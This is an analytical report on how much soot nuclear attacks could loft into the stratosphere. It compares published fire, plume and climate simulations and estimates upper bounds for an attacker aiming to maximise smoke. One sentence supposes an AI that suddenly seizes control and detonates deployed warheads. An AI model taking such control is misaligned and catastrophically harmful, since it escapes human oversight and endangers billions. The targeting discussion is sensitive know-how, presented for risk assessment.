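For their 2007 estimate, Toon and colleagues assumed that burning a kilogram of wood produces 10 grams of soot, compared with 60 for petroleum products, 80 for plastics and 100 for asphalt roofing. Wood made up 83 percent of the fuel but produced only about 40 percent of the soot. The weighted average was about 20 g/kg, which they reduced by a fifth to 16 g/kg to account for soot that rain removes. Plastics use per person in the United States doubled between 1980 and 1995, but doubling the plastics in their inventory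 raises the final figure only from 16 to 18 g/kg.

Most measured fires produce less than 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel burned. The National Academies give about 0.5 g/kg for forest fires, 1.4 for burning garbage and 7.7 for burning buildings. Oil is much sootier. Two estimates for the slicks burned after the Deepwater Horizon spill are 39 and 53 g/kg. A city contains some oil and a great deal of plastic, so an average of 20 g/kg is possible, but that is 2.6 times the figure for buildings.

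The measured values may be too low for a mass fire. On Fire Science Show, Welch explains that the soot values in engineering handbooks come from small fires with plenty of air. A burning room that runs short of oxygen can produce far more. He cites experiments in a scaled-down room where burning polystyrene turned about 60 percent of its mass into soot. Some of the soot in the room would burn once the hot gases met fresh air outside, though, and Welch was not sure the experimenters had measured how much. A firestorm's winds might also supply more air to some buildings. Pittock's group found that even in simple test fires, the soot from each type of material was uncertain by at least a factor of two.

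### One square kilometre, low and high

The table applies low and high published values to one square kilometre of city that burns from edge to edge.

| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel load | 14 kg/m² | 63 kg/m² |
| Fraction consumed | 19% | 100% |
| Emission factor | 7.7 g/kg | 20 g/kg |
| Soot emitted | 20 tonnes | 1,260 tonnes |

The low column combines the bottom of Bush's range for American cities, the smallest burned share in earlier studies and the measured emission factor for buildings. The high column combines the 2008 rule for 5,000 people per square kilometre, a firestorm that burns everything and the emission factor that Toon's group used. No term differs by much more than a factor of five between the columns, but the differences multiply, making the high result about 60 times the low one. The National Research Council's figure of 240 tonnes lies between the two results.

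Estimates of the area burned by a 100 kt explosion also differ, with one at 25 km² and another at 87 km². This further factor of 3.5 would bring the total difference to a factor of more than 200.

The errors in the terms are partly linked, because dense fuel makes a firestorm more likely and a firestorm burns more of the fuel. The terms are therefore more likely to be all low or all high together than if the errors were independent. The fuel load varies by a factor of 4.5 in the table, partly because some districts hold more fuel than others. The other two terms together vary by a factor of nearly 14, much of it because researchers have measured so little in burning cities.

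## Whether the soot reaches the stratosphere

The effect of a burning city's soot on the climate depends on how much soot the fire emits and how high it rises. Nearly all rain forms in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is 7 or 8 km deep near the poles and 16 to 18 km deep near the equator. To last for years, soot has to cross the top of this layer, the tropopause, into the stratosphere, where there is almost no rain to wash it out.

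### How a plume rises

A fire heats the air above it, which rises because it is lighter than the surrounding air. Rising air expands and cools by about 10°C per kilometre, as long as no water condenses in it. The surrounding air typically cools by only about 6°C per kilometre of height, so the temperature difference between a dry plume and its surroundings shrinks by about 4°C with every kilometre the plume climbs. The plume stops rising when it is no warmer than the air beside it. A dry plume at 1 km would have to be about 56°C warmer than its surroundings to reach a tropopause at 15 km.

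Few plumes are that hot, because they draw in cool air from the sides, a process called entrainment. A kilometre up, the plume of even an intense city fire is probably only a few tens of degrees warmer than the surrounding air. A wide plume keeps its heat better than a narrow one because a smaller share of its air is near the edge. According to the National Academies, a fire that burns across a whole area therefore sends smoke higher than a line of flame covering the same area, and strong winds lower the plume by mixing in more outside air.

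Moisture can supply the missing heat. Air near the ground contains water vapour, and burning fuel adds more. As the plume cools, the vapour condenses into cloud droplets, which may later freeze. Condensation and freezing both release heat, called latent heat, which also drives thunderstorms. In simulations that the National Academies reviewed, this heat can raise a plume by several kilometres.

At the tropopause, the surrounding air stops getting colder with height, and farther up it gets warmer because ozone in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight. The plume still cools as it expands, so it soon becomes colder and heavier than the air around it, stops rising and spreads sideways. Its momentum can carry some smoke into the stratosphere, but much may stop just below the tropopause. The plume from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 km, and modellers often place the tropopause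 at 12 km for such latitudes.

A plume's height depends on how fast the fuel burns as well as how much there is. Dry wood releases about 15 megajoules per kilogram. Burning 9 kg per square metre in one hour would give off about 38 kilowatts per square metre. Burning 100 kg per square metre over six hours would give off about 69 kilowatts per square metre, which is less than double the output even though there is eleven times as much fuel. Doubling a city's fuel load might therefore lengthen the fire more than it heats the plume, and fuel that smoulders under rubble for days would add little to the plume's height.

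### What rain removes

The moisture that lifts soot can also wash it out. Cloud droplets form on some soot particles and collide with others. When the droplets fall as rain, they take the soot with them.

Fresh soot repels water, which makes it a poor seed for cloud droplets. As it ages, it mixes with other particles and gains a coating of organic compounds and sulphates that attract water. The National Academies cite measurements of wildfire soot in which this change had a characteristic time of 29 hours. Because a plume rises in minutes to hours, much of its soot might reach the top before it attracts much water. But the smoke over a burning city could be far denser than the wildfire smoke measured, and soot might age faster in dense smoke because the particles collide more often.

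Toon's group assumes that rain removes 20 percent of the soot as it rises, leaving 80 percent. In 1990, Turco and colleagues estimated this loss at 10 to 25 percent. That range is narrow, given that the National Academies found no experimental data on how much soot is removed by rain from fires started by nuclear explosions.

### Days below, years above

Without rain, soot would stay up for a long time even in the troposphere, because such small particles fall very slowly. In calm air near the ground, a particle 1 micrometre across falls about 3 metres a day, and one 0.1 micrometres across falls about 8 centimetres. Particles fall somewhat faster in the thin air of the stratosphere, but sunlight can heat soot enough to offset the fall.

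Scientists usually describe the lifetime of airborne particles by the e-folding time, the time it takes for their mass to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. This is about a week for particles in the troposphere that take up water, so only about 1.4 percent would remain after 30 days. Particles from tropical volcanic eruptions have an e-folding time of about two years in the stratosphere. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated 8.7 years for soot from a regional nuclear war, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. At 8.7 years, 89 percent of the soot would remain after one year and 32 percent after ten.

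Because of this difference, even a small share of the soot would matter if it reached the stratosphere. With an e-folding time of four years there and one week below, a tonne of soot in the stratosphere would last about 200 times as long on average as a tonne beneath it. If 1 percent of the soot got that high, and every tonne blocked light at the same rate, that 1 percent would block about twice as much light over its lifetime as the other 99 percent.

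Latitude also affects how easily smoke reaches the stratosphere and how long it stays there. Stratospheric air rises over the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks there, taking about three years to turn over. Near the poles, smoke has less far to climb because the tropopause is lower, but the sinking air usually removes it sooner.

### Rising again in sunlight

Soot from a plume that stops below the tropopause can still reach the stratosphere through self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the smoke and makes it rise. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated the smoke from 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities, where strong sunlight lifted it into the high stratosphere. In climate simulations that Toon and colleagues published in 2019, even smoke that started 3.5 to 7 km below the tropopause eventually rose into the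 stratosphere.

To reach the stratosphere, soot has to rise above the weather before rain removes it. Soot that starts at 9 km has only a few kilometres to go and is already above much of the cloud, while soot that starts at 3 km has to pass through most of the weather. The height at which the plume first stops is therefore very important, even though the soot can rise further afterwards.

How fast the smoke rises also depends on how black it is. After the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, satellites tracked smoke that rose from 14 to 30 km in about two months, and models could reproduce the rise with smoke that was only 2 to 2.5 percent black carbon. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which rises much faster and higher and so lasts longer. City smoke is probably blacker than forest smoke, but it wouldn't be pure black carbon, so these simulations may exaggerate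 how long the soot would last.

### The Los Alamos simulation

Most climate studies assume how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the amount. They took a scenario from earlier studies in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15 kt weapons. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then used the result in a global climate model.

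As a check, they first ran the climate model with the older assumption of 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 km, and the effects on temperature and rainfall resembled those in earlier work. They then used the soot from their own fire simulations, which produced about 3.7 Tg. The vast majority of it never rose above about 12 km and was soon removed by rain, and none of these runs produced a nuclear winter.

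The dispute is mainly about how high the soot would rise. Earlier studies assumed the fires would emit 6.25 Tg of soot, less than twice the Los Alamos figure, and the Los Alamos climate model responded to soot at high altitude much as the other models did. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), an outside comparison of Reisner's study with Mills's, attributes their opposite conclusions to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire it expects.

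The Los Alamos group simulated a fire in a suburban district of an American city and estimated its fuel from satellite images. The average fuel load was about 9 kg/m². Accounts differ on whether that figure describes the burning core or the whole simulated area. If it describes the whole area, critics estimate that the target itself held only about 1.4 kg/m². Even 9 kg/m² is less than the average for American cities in Bush's survey. The simulation used dry air, so no water vapour condensed to heat the plume, and it covered only 40 minutes.

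### Robock's objections and the reply

In 2019 Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, left out latent heat and ended too soon. They also said it represented a suburb instead of a dense city and had not produced a firestorm. The Los Alamos group answered the same year in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*.

The group replied that the surface wind was 2.4 metres per second. A study of wartime fires put the upper limit for a firestorm at about 3.6 metres per second, so the wind alone should not have prevented one. The group agreed that the role of latent heat needed more research. It defended the short run by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes out early in a fire. It also accepted that its fire was not a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense population centres of India and Pakistan,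 where concrete buildings dominate.

To answer the objection about fuel, the group ran two more simulations, one with about 40 kg/m² of fuel, near the supposed minimum for a firestorm, and one with 726 kg/m². The table gives totals for 100 fires. The first row is a version of the 2018 simulation that includes rubble, so its soot total is slightly below 3.7 Tg.

| Simulation | Fuel load | Soot emitted | Soot in the stratosphere within 40 minutes | Share |
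|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, with rubble | about 9 kg/m² | 3.16 Tg | 0.20 Tg | 6.2% |
| 2019, more fuel | about 40 kg/m² | 8.45 Tg | 0.46 Tg | 5.5% |
| 2019, densest fuel | 726 kg/m² | 23.77 Tg | 1.53 Tg | 6.4% |

The densest case has more fuel than the highest published estimate for the parts of Hamburg that burned. It clearly produced a firestorm, with updraughts of nearly 180 metres per second. It put about eight times as much soot into the stratosphere as the 2018 case, but the share of soot that got there hardly changed. If this result is right, an attacker who targeted dense fuel would make more soot but wouldn't send a larger share of it to the stratosphere. The Los Alamos group thinks all its soot masses are too high, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100, because its model turned all the burned fuel into soot.

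That assumption also gives an estimate of how much fuel had burned. In the densest case, each fire emitted about 0.24 Tg of soot. If all the burned fuel became soot, the fire had burned only the fuel on a third of a square kilometre. The simulated fire would therefore have burned, within 40 minutes, less than 3 percent of the fuel in an area the size of the 13 km² that burned at Hiroshima.

A short simulation may be adequate for a suburb with little fuel, but it is much less convincing for a firestorm like Hiroshima's, which peaked hours after the explosion. The densest Los Alamos case covers only the early part of a very hot fire in dry air, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same fire burned for hours in humid air.

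### The Livermore simulations

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, studied the same war between India and Pakistan in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model that included moisture, then put the smoke into a global climate model.

Their results depended on how much fuel burned. With 10 kg of fuel per square metre, the soot stayed in the troposphere and disappeared quickly, without affecting the global climate. With 160 kg per square metre, in 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground. It dimmed sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

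Livermore's result with little fuel agrees with the original Los Alamos result, but its result with dense fuel supports Robock and Toon's view that such soot can reach the stratosphere. Both laboratories work for the NNSA, so this part of the dispute isn't simply between weapons scientists and university scientists.

Wagman's group assumed that 80 percent of the soot would survive the rise, and did not calculate this independently. It released 5 Tg per 100 fires into the climate model to match earlier studies, which had already subtracted a fifth for rain, and its plume model did not remove any more. The dense case shows that a hot enough plume can carry soot to a great height, but it also assumed that every explosion would start a firestorm, on flat ground with evenly spread fuel.

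The dense case also burns as much fuel as Toon's group assumed for Hiroshima, which is about four times Rodden's estimate. Most cities probably fall between Livermore's two cases, especially since its figures include only fuel that burns. Under the National Research Council's assumptions, for example, 30 kg/m² would burn.

Some older evidence covers that middle range. In 1986 Penner and colleagues simulated city fires with fuel loads of 30 and 100 kg/m². *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* reports that most of the smoke from the 30 kg/m² fire stopped between about 3 and 5 km, while the smoke from the 100 kg/m² fire was thickest just below 11 km. The Livermore plumes also rose higher with more fuel. These studies suggest that the fuel load needed to send soot to great heights may be well above an American city's average, though the exact amount probably varies with the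 weather.

### What weather does to the same fire

In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, Stephanie Redfern, Toon and colleagues tested how weather affects the height smoke reaches. They varied wind, humidity and the stability of the air near the ground, and kept the fuel at 13 kg/m² of logging debris, the densest fuel their model offered. Each fire started at once across a circle with a radius of 2 or 4 km and burned for 90 minutes. The table gives the share of smoke that rose above 9 km, into the upper troposphere or higher, and the share that rose above the tropopause, which was at 12 km in their simulations.

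| Weather | 2 km fire: above 9 km | 2 km fire: above 12 km | 4 km fire: above 9 km | 4 km fire: above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wind 7.5 m/s | 0.01% | 0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Dry, wind 2.5 m/s | 9.3% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Dry, wind 0.5 m/s | 15.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 25% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 7.2% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 75% humidity, wind 2.5 m/s | 30.8% | 6.9% | 19.8% | 2.6% |

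For the smaller fire, weather alone changed the share of smoke above 9 km from almost nothing to nearly a third. Humidity had the largest effect. At 25 percent humidity, less smoke stayed above 9 km than in dry air, because rain formed in the smaller fire's plume and the sinking air brought smoke down.

A larger fire sent more smoke above 9 km, but usually a smaller share of what it produced. The 4 km fire covered four times the area of the 2 km fire, but at 75 percent humidity it put only about 2.7 times as much smoke that high. In strong wind, the larger fire sent up a larger share, because its plume was powerful enough to lift some smoke through the wind, while nearly all the smoke from the smaller fire stayed low.

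These fires had little more fuel than the one at Los Alamos, and they did not become firestorms either. But in the most humid case, most of the smoke from the smaller fire stopped between 6 and 9 km, whereas most of the Los Alamos smoke stayed in the lowest kilometre. Fuel load therefore can't fully explain the Los Alamos result. The comparison is imperfect because Redfern's model burned most of the fuel in the starting area within a few minutes, which gave the plume a strong initial push. The model also treated smoke as a passive tracer that neither formed cloud droplets nor rose further in sunlight.

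More detailed models may reduce some of this uncertainty. *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) describes simulations of a 2019 American wildfire in which the fire and the storm cloud above it affect each other. Models of city fires are less developed. The National Academies concluded that current atmospheric models can predict how high a plume will rise, given the right weather and a good description of the fire. The main gap is in describing the fire, especially its size, shape, and output of heat, moisture and smoke over time.

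### What share of the soot gets high enough

Published estimates range from less than 1 percent to 80 percent of the soot, partly because they measure different things. The Los Alamos figure of about 6 percent is the share that crosses into the stratosphere within 40 minutes. Toon's 80 percent is the share that rain doesn't remove as the smoke rises, and much of it may start in the upper troposphere and reach the stratosphere days later. In Redfern's most humid case, 6.9 percent of the smoke from the smaller fire was above 12 km after 90 minutes, but another 24 percent was between 9 and 12 km, where sunlight might lift it further.

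Evidence from real fires is inconclusive. The National Academies estimate that 28 percent of the smoke particles from the Australian wildfires reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. The smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed in the troposphere.

An estimate that about 6 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere is probably too low for a humid firestorm, because it omits latent heat and later self-lofting. A reasonable high estimate is 80 percent, but no fire simulation has shown that a real city would reach it.

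### How the choice of targets changes the share

Suppose two districts of equal area burn, one with 10 kg of fuel per square metre and the other with 60 kg, and both emit the same amount of soot per kilogram of fuel. The second district emits six times as much soot as the first. If 6 percent of the soot from each district reaches the stratosphere, the second also puts six times as much there. If the second district's hotter fire raises its share to 80 percent, it puts 80 times as much there as the first.

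The Livermore results suggest that the share of soot reaching the stratosphere rises with fuel load, while the Los Alamos results suggest that it doesn't. The Livermore simulations are the better guide here because they include moisture. The Los Alamos group considers firestorms unlikely in cities built mainly of concrete, but an attacker seeking the most smoke could avoid those cities. Low estimates for suburbs or concrete cities therefore aren't upper limits for such an attack.

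The choice of targets matters much less if we start from one of Toon's estimates. His group already assumes that 80 percent of the soot survives the rise, so raising the share to 100 percent would increase the amount reaching the stratosphere by only a quarter. Any larger increase would have to come from burning more fuel or fuel that makes more soot.

An attacker with thousands of warheads would also run out of dense districts, so later fires would burn in sparser areas, where each square kilometre emits less soot and the plume may not rise as high. The air would not be calm and humid over every city at once. Applying the highest share of soot that reaches the stratosphere in a single simulated fire to every fire would therefore overestimate the total, even if that share is right for the densest districts.

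## The most smoke today's warheads could make

The published estimate closest to a smoke-maximizing attack comes from Toon and colleagues, who in 2008 considered a war in which Russia and the United States each fired 2,200 warheads at cities, the most that a 2002 treaty would let either deploy. They calculated that these 4,400 explosions, of 100 kt each, would put 180 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In each of the nine countries attacked, they targeted the most heavily populated areas first. Because they estimated fuel from population, these were also the areas with the most to burn.

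The group wrote that its scenarios covered a wide range of attacks but not the extremes, and it left out about 1,000 warheads that other countries owned at the time. An attacker who aimed every warhead in the world to make the most smoke should be able to exceed 180 Tg, if the method behind that number is right.

### Inside the 180 Tg estimate

In this scenario each explosion burns 86.6 km², and no two fires overlap. All the fuel inside each circle burns, and rain removes a fifth of the soot on the way up. Combined with the fuel rule and emission factor described earlier, these assumptions reduce to one line:

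soot in tonnes per km² = 0.18 × people per km² + 130

Together the fires would cover 381,000 km², equal to about a fifth of the world's urban land, which Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* puts at around 1.9 million km².

The formula's constant of 130 tonnes per square kilometre supplies about 50 Tg of the soot. The formula implies that the other 130 Tg comes from the fuel of about 725 million people, or about 1,900 people per square kilometre burned. Because the constant overstates the soot from urban vegetation, 130 Tg may be a better total for this attack, even if all the other assumptions hold.

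Two simplifications, however, lower the smoke estimate. The calculation assumes 100 kt warheads, but the average usable warhead today has a yield of 150 to 210 kt. Toon's group called its totals lower limits because real yields were larger. The calculation also assumes that nothing burns in the wide gaps between the circles, though some fires would surely spread into them.

### Diminishing returns

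Multiplying 180 Tg by 12,000/4,400 gives about 490 Tg. This is too high because, for two reasons, the additional warheads would ignite less fuel on average than those in the 2008 attack.

Fuel burns only once, so a second explosion over the same ground adds little smoke. In the late 1980s Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues modelled a Soviet attack on the United States with 3,030 warheads of 500 kt, aimed at bases, harbours, refineries and fuel stores. According to Toon and colleagues, the 3,030 targets came to only 348 separate sites when overlapping explosions were counted as one, an average of almost nine warheads per site.

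Even if no strikes overlap, an attacker runs out of densely populated areas to hit. Toon's group calculated that the first quarter to third of the strikes on a country made half the soot of a 2,000-warhead attack. The last strikes on one country in the scenario hit places with only about 550 people per square kilometre. The formula gives 230 tonnes of soot per square kilometre there, more than half of it from the doubtful constant.

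If a quarter to a third of the strikes make half the soot, then doubling the soot takes three to four times as many strikes. Going from 4,400 warheads to the full inventory of 12,187 is a 2.8-fold increase, but it would multiply the soot by only 1.7 to 1.9, for a total of 300 to 340 Tg. This is a rough extrapolation because it extends the pattern somewhat beyond the 2,000 strikes per country that the group plotted.

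Because each additional warhead adds less soot than the last, a cut in warheads also reduces soot by a smaller percentage. An AI that seized control suddenly might explode about 3,600 deployed warheads, 18 percent fewer than in the 2008 scenario. If the same pattern held, the soot would fall by only about a tenth, to 160 Tg.

### Looking beyond nine countries

The figure of 300 to 340 Tg is based only on strikes inside the nine countries of the 2008 scenario. An attacker that wanted only to make smoke would have no reason to limit its strikes to those countries.

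It is less clear how much more smoke an attacker could make by choosing targets for that purpose. Toon and colleagues wrote that their results "can be relatively insensitive" to how an attacker distributes strikes among countries. Dividing 200 warheads between two neighbouring countries, for example, made about as much soot as aiming them all at one. Such swaps add little soot because the attacker has already burned the densest areas in both countries and is choosing between thinly populated ones. But the group added that using fewer weapons on very densely populated regions would reduce the soot.

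The 2008 scenario fell far short of the most smoke an attacker could make. About 4.6 billion people, a little over half of the world's population, live in towns and cities, though the number depends on what counts as a town. The attack burned the flammable material around roughly one in six of them. Urban land averages about 2,400 people per square kilometre, but the land that burned in the scenario averaged only 1,900, so many of the strikes must have spilled over into suburbs and countryside while dense cities elsewhere stayed intact.

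If all 12,187 warheads instead each burned 86.6 km² of urban land of average density, the fires would cover a little over half of the world's urban land and put about 450 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, leaving out the constant. An attacker could produce more soot by choosing denser land. But a round fire ten kilometres across does not match the shape of a town, and most towns are too small to fill one, so some of the burned area would lie outside urban land. No published calculation settles how far these two effects cancel. So 490 Tg is too high for a larger version of the 2008 attack, but it may be about right for a worldwide attack under the same assumptions about fire.

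### What the choice of targets is worth

For comparison, a war in which the two largest powers aim mainly at military targets would make roughly 25 to 36 Tg of soot. This estimate uses the National Academies' large scenario to represent such a war, with 400 of the 2,000 warheads, with a combined yield of 88 Mt, exploding in or next to urban areas. It applies the soot rates from the attack modeled in 2008, which were 0.28 Tg per megaton for the part that fell on the United States and 0.41 Tg per megaton overall.

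This baseline could be too high or too low. An explosion next to a city burns some open land, which lowers the total. The 1,600 explosions outside urban areas would raise it, because some of them would burn small towns and industrial plants.

If the attacker aimed the same 2,000 warheads at populated areas, as in the 2008 scenario, the attack would make 110 to 120 Tg of smoke, even at only 100 kt per warhead. Changing the targets would therefore multiply the smoke by three to five. The rest of the difference between a military war and the worldwide attack comes from using six times as many warheads and targeting fuel in more countries.

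The result is similar for the Cold War attack on the United States. Toon and colleagues converted the smoke that Bush's group had calculated for that attack into about 21 Tg of soot. They calculated that 1,000 warheads of 100 kt, aimed at the US population, would make 28 Tg, which is four times as much soot per warhead and twenty times as much per megaton as in the Cold War attack.

The two attacks differed by only a third in total smoke, though. Bush's group had not aimed at cities, but its attack still destroyed half of the country's urban area because so many military and industrial sites are in or near cities. Changing the targets makes a much larger difference in a war with few warheads near cities than in one with thousands.

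### If every city burned

All of these totals depend on how much ground a warhead burns. If the area grows in proportion to yield, as Toon assumes, the real arsenals could burn more land than the 100 kt warheads in the calculations above. The total inventory has a yield of roughly 1,750 to 2,630 Mt, which would be enough to burn 1.5 to 2.3 million km², about as much as all the urban land on Earth. The amount of fuel, rather than the number of warheads, would then limit the smoke.

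The fuel limit is simple to calculate:

most soot = urban population × fuel per person × emission factor

If every town and city burned completely, the fires would produce about 1,000 Tg of smoke, assuming 4.6 billion residents, 11 tonnes of fuel per person and an emission factor of 2 percent. No choice of targets could produce more. If rain removed a fifth of the smoke, about 800 Tg would remain.

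The population figure is accurate to perhaps 10 or 20 percent, with most of the uncertainty coming from how a town is defined. The other two inputs are much less certain, so the table combines low and high values for them. The low emission factor, 7.7 g/kg, is for ordinary building fires, and the high one, 22.5 g/kg, allows for twice as much plastic. The table assumes that one billion of the city dwellers live in rich countries.

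| Assumptions | Fuel in the world's cities | Emission factor | Soot emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 7 tonnes per person in rich countries, half that elsewhere | 19,600 Tg | 7.7 g/kg | 150 Tg |
| 11 tonnes in rich countries, half that elsewhere | 30,800 Tg | 20 g/kg | 620 Tg |
| 11 tonnes everywhere | 50,600 Tg | 20 g/kg | 1,000 Tg |
| High: 15 tonnes everywhere | 69,000 Tg | 22.5 g/kg | 1,550 Tg |

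The second row is more believable than the third, because it is hard to defend assuming that everyone in the world's poorer cities has as much furniture, timber and plastic as an American had in 1980. But after China's growth, half that amount is too low for a large part of that population, so the fuel estimates support a central figure somewhere between 600 and 1,000 Tg. The high row is the safe choice for an upper bound. The low row assumes that city fires make no more soot than ordinary building fires and that cities hold as little fuel as the lower estimates suggest. If both are true, burning every city in the world would emit only about as much soot as climate models inject in the standard severe case.

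Fuel outside the cities adds little to the limit. Including the world's villages, at 11 tonnes of fuel per person, would bring the total to about 1,800 Tg, but their roughly 3.5 billion people are spread over too much farmland for 12,000 fires to reach. The 11-tonne figure already includes petroleum, so oil stores don't need to be added separately. Forests are a poor source because they produce little soot for the amount burned. At the National Academies' emission factor, making 100 Tg of soot would take 200 billion tonnes of burned vegetation, around 500 times what burned in Australia in 2019–20.

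Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI could explode nuclear weapons over the most fuel-dense areas on the planet and still make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. His article gives no mass for either amount of ash, so it does not help estimate the most smoke today's warheads could make.

The next table collects the estimates, all on Toon's assumptions about fire and rain.

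| Attack | Warheads exploded | Soot in the upper atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia war on mainly military targets | 2,000, with 400 in or next to cities | 25–36 Tg |
| The same number aimed at populated areas | 2,000 | 110–120 Tg |
| Deployed warheads only | 3,600 | 160 Tg |
| The 2008 scenario | 4,400 | 180 Tg |
| Total inventory, same nine countries | 12,187 | 300–340 Tg |
| Total inventory, average urban land worldwide | 12,187 | 450 Tg |
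| All urban fuel, at 11 tonnes per person | enough to burn every city | 800 Tg |

### A critic's six corrections

All the totals in that table could be far too high. *Nuclear winter*, a 2022 post on the military history and technology blog Naval Gazing (not the 1983 TTAPS paper of the same title), argues that the 2008 estimate exaggerates the soot by a factor of 48 to 468. That range comes from multiplying six corrections together.

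| Correction | Factor | Does it hold for a smoke-maximizing attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Toon's group used too many warheads | 1.5 | No |
| Real war plans do not choose targets for flammability | 2 | No |
| Hiroshima burned more easily than a normal city | 2 | Partly |
| Cities burn less easily now than in the 1940s | 1–2 | Partly |
| Burned area grows more slowly than yield | 2–3 | Partly |
| Less soot reaches the stratosphere | 4–13 | Yes, though the size is in dispute |

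The corrections reduce 180 Tg to between 0.4 and 4 Tg, less than the usual figure for a regional war. The author concludes that an all-out war between the United States and Russia would at most resemble what Robock and Toon predict for a war between India and Pakistan.

The first two corrections concern how governments would fight. Russia and the United States have fewer than 4,400 deployed warheads, but we assume here that one attacker controls all 9,745 in the world's military stockpile. Even in an ordinary war, the correction for having fewer warheads is too large. An attacker with two thirds as many warheads would skip the strikes that would make the least soot, so the soot would fall by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3 instead of 1.5.

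The author calls it "obvious nonsense for any serious targeting plan" to choose targets by how much fuel is nearby and keep the fires from overlapping. This is a fair criticism of a forecast of war, because hardened military targets often stand close together and many silos are far from any city. It doesn't apply to an upper bound, which assumes the weapons are aimed to burn as much fuel as possible.

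The author also finds it suspicious that Bush's group got less soot from 3,030 large warheads than Toon's group got from 1,000 small ones. The overlap explains most of the difference, because Bush's warheads burned a similar area many times over.

### How easily cities burn

The author's next two corrections concern the cities themselves and are better supported. The fire in Nagasaki burned only a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, although the bombs had similar yields, so a method that scales every fire from Hiroshima is based on the larger of the two fires. The fire raids of 1945 also suggest that Japanese cities were unusually flammable. By the author's figures, 1,665 tons of bombs burned 41 km² of Tokyo, while 3,900 tons burned about 6.5 km² of Dresden. The area burned per ton of bombs was about 15 times as large in Tokyo.

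An attacker trying to make the most smoke could partly get around this by avoiding hilly cities and concrete ones, but few large cities today are built like Tokyo in 1945. The more warheads it used, the less selective it could be, and an attack with the whole inventory would have to hit nearly every kind of city.

The evidence that modern cities are harder to burn is weaker. The author cites a halving of fire deaths per person since the 1940s, but that number depends heavily on alarms, exits and fire brigades, and a nuclear explosion would leave few brigades able to work. Rubble and concrete are better reasons to expect less burning. The author's range for this correction starts at 1, which means no effect.

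### How the burned area grows with yield

Toon's group assumed that a weapon with ten times the yield burns ten times the area. According to the blog post, however, most of the burned area comes from fire spreading through wreckage, so the burned area should grow in proportion to the area of blast damage, which increases with the two-thirds power of yield. The area ignited directly by the flash grows a little faster, roughly with the 0.8 power. By the post's calculation, Toon's assumption overstates the area burned by a 400 kt warhead by a factor of 2 or 3.

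But Toon's group used 100 kt warheads, not 400 kt, and for 100 kt the same two rules give factors of only 1.5 and 1.9. There is also a physical argument that the ignited area should grow nearly in proportion to yield. Blast weakens quickly because the shock wave loses energy as it travels, whereas heat in perfectly clear air only spreads over a larger sphere. If each kind of material catches fire at a fixed amount of heat, the ignited area in clear air is proportional to yield. Haze, cloud and buildings absorb some of the heat, so the real growth is slower, by an amount that varies with the weather.

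Smaller fires would also matter less to an attacker with spare warheads. If each explosion burned half the area, it would produce only about a third less soot, because the fires would stay within denser districts. Other warheads could then burn some of the remaining fuel.

Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapon Destructiveness*, another post on the same blog, gives a larger area. It estimates that each bomb destroys 34.2 square miles and that a full nuclear war would destroy at most about 137,000 square miles (355,000 km²). That is close to the 381,000 km² in the 2008 scenario, with about 4,000 bombs instead of 4,400. The comparison is loose, since the blog counts blast damage and its bombs are probably more powerful than 100 kt, but it suggests that the area in Toon's scenario is not absurd for existing weapons.

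### An argument from destroyed area

Another reason to doubt the large totals is that nuclear weapons can destroy only a small share of the world's urban land. Our World in Data has calculated how much area each nuclear power could destroy, using a dataset by the researcher Kyungwon Suh. The calculation converts each warhead into "equivalent megatons", which give small warheads more weight than their yield alone would, and counts 51.8 km² of destruction per equivalent megaton.

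By that rule, today's 12,187 warheads could burn 170,000 to 230,000 km² if they all had the average yield, and somewhat less with a realistic mix of yields. That is at most an eighth of the world's urban land, so an attack that burned "every city" looks impossible.

The published data can't support that conclusion. They end in 2010, and each figure covers only the long-range (strategic) warheads that one country could deliver in a single strike. More importantly, the figures give the area where blast would destroy unprotected buildings, and a fire can extend well beyond it. For a 100 kt warhead, the rule gives 11 km², while the fire studies assume that 25 to 87 km² would burn.

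An attacker would begin with the densest districts, so an eighth of the land would hold more than an eighth of the fuel. Even at the average soot per square kilometre in the 2008 scenario, fires confined to the blast area would put 80 to 110 Tg into the upper atmosphere. The National Research Council's assumptions imply 240 tonnes of soot per square kilometre, at which the same fires would emit 40 to 55 Tg before rain removed any. The limited area is therefore a good reason to doubt the largest totals, such as 800 Tg, but it doesn't reduce the smoke to a few teragrams.

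### The correction that matters most

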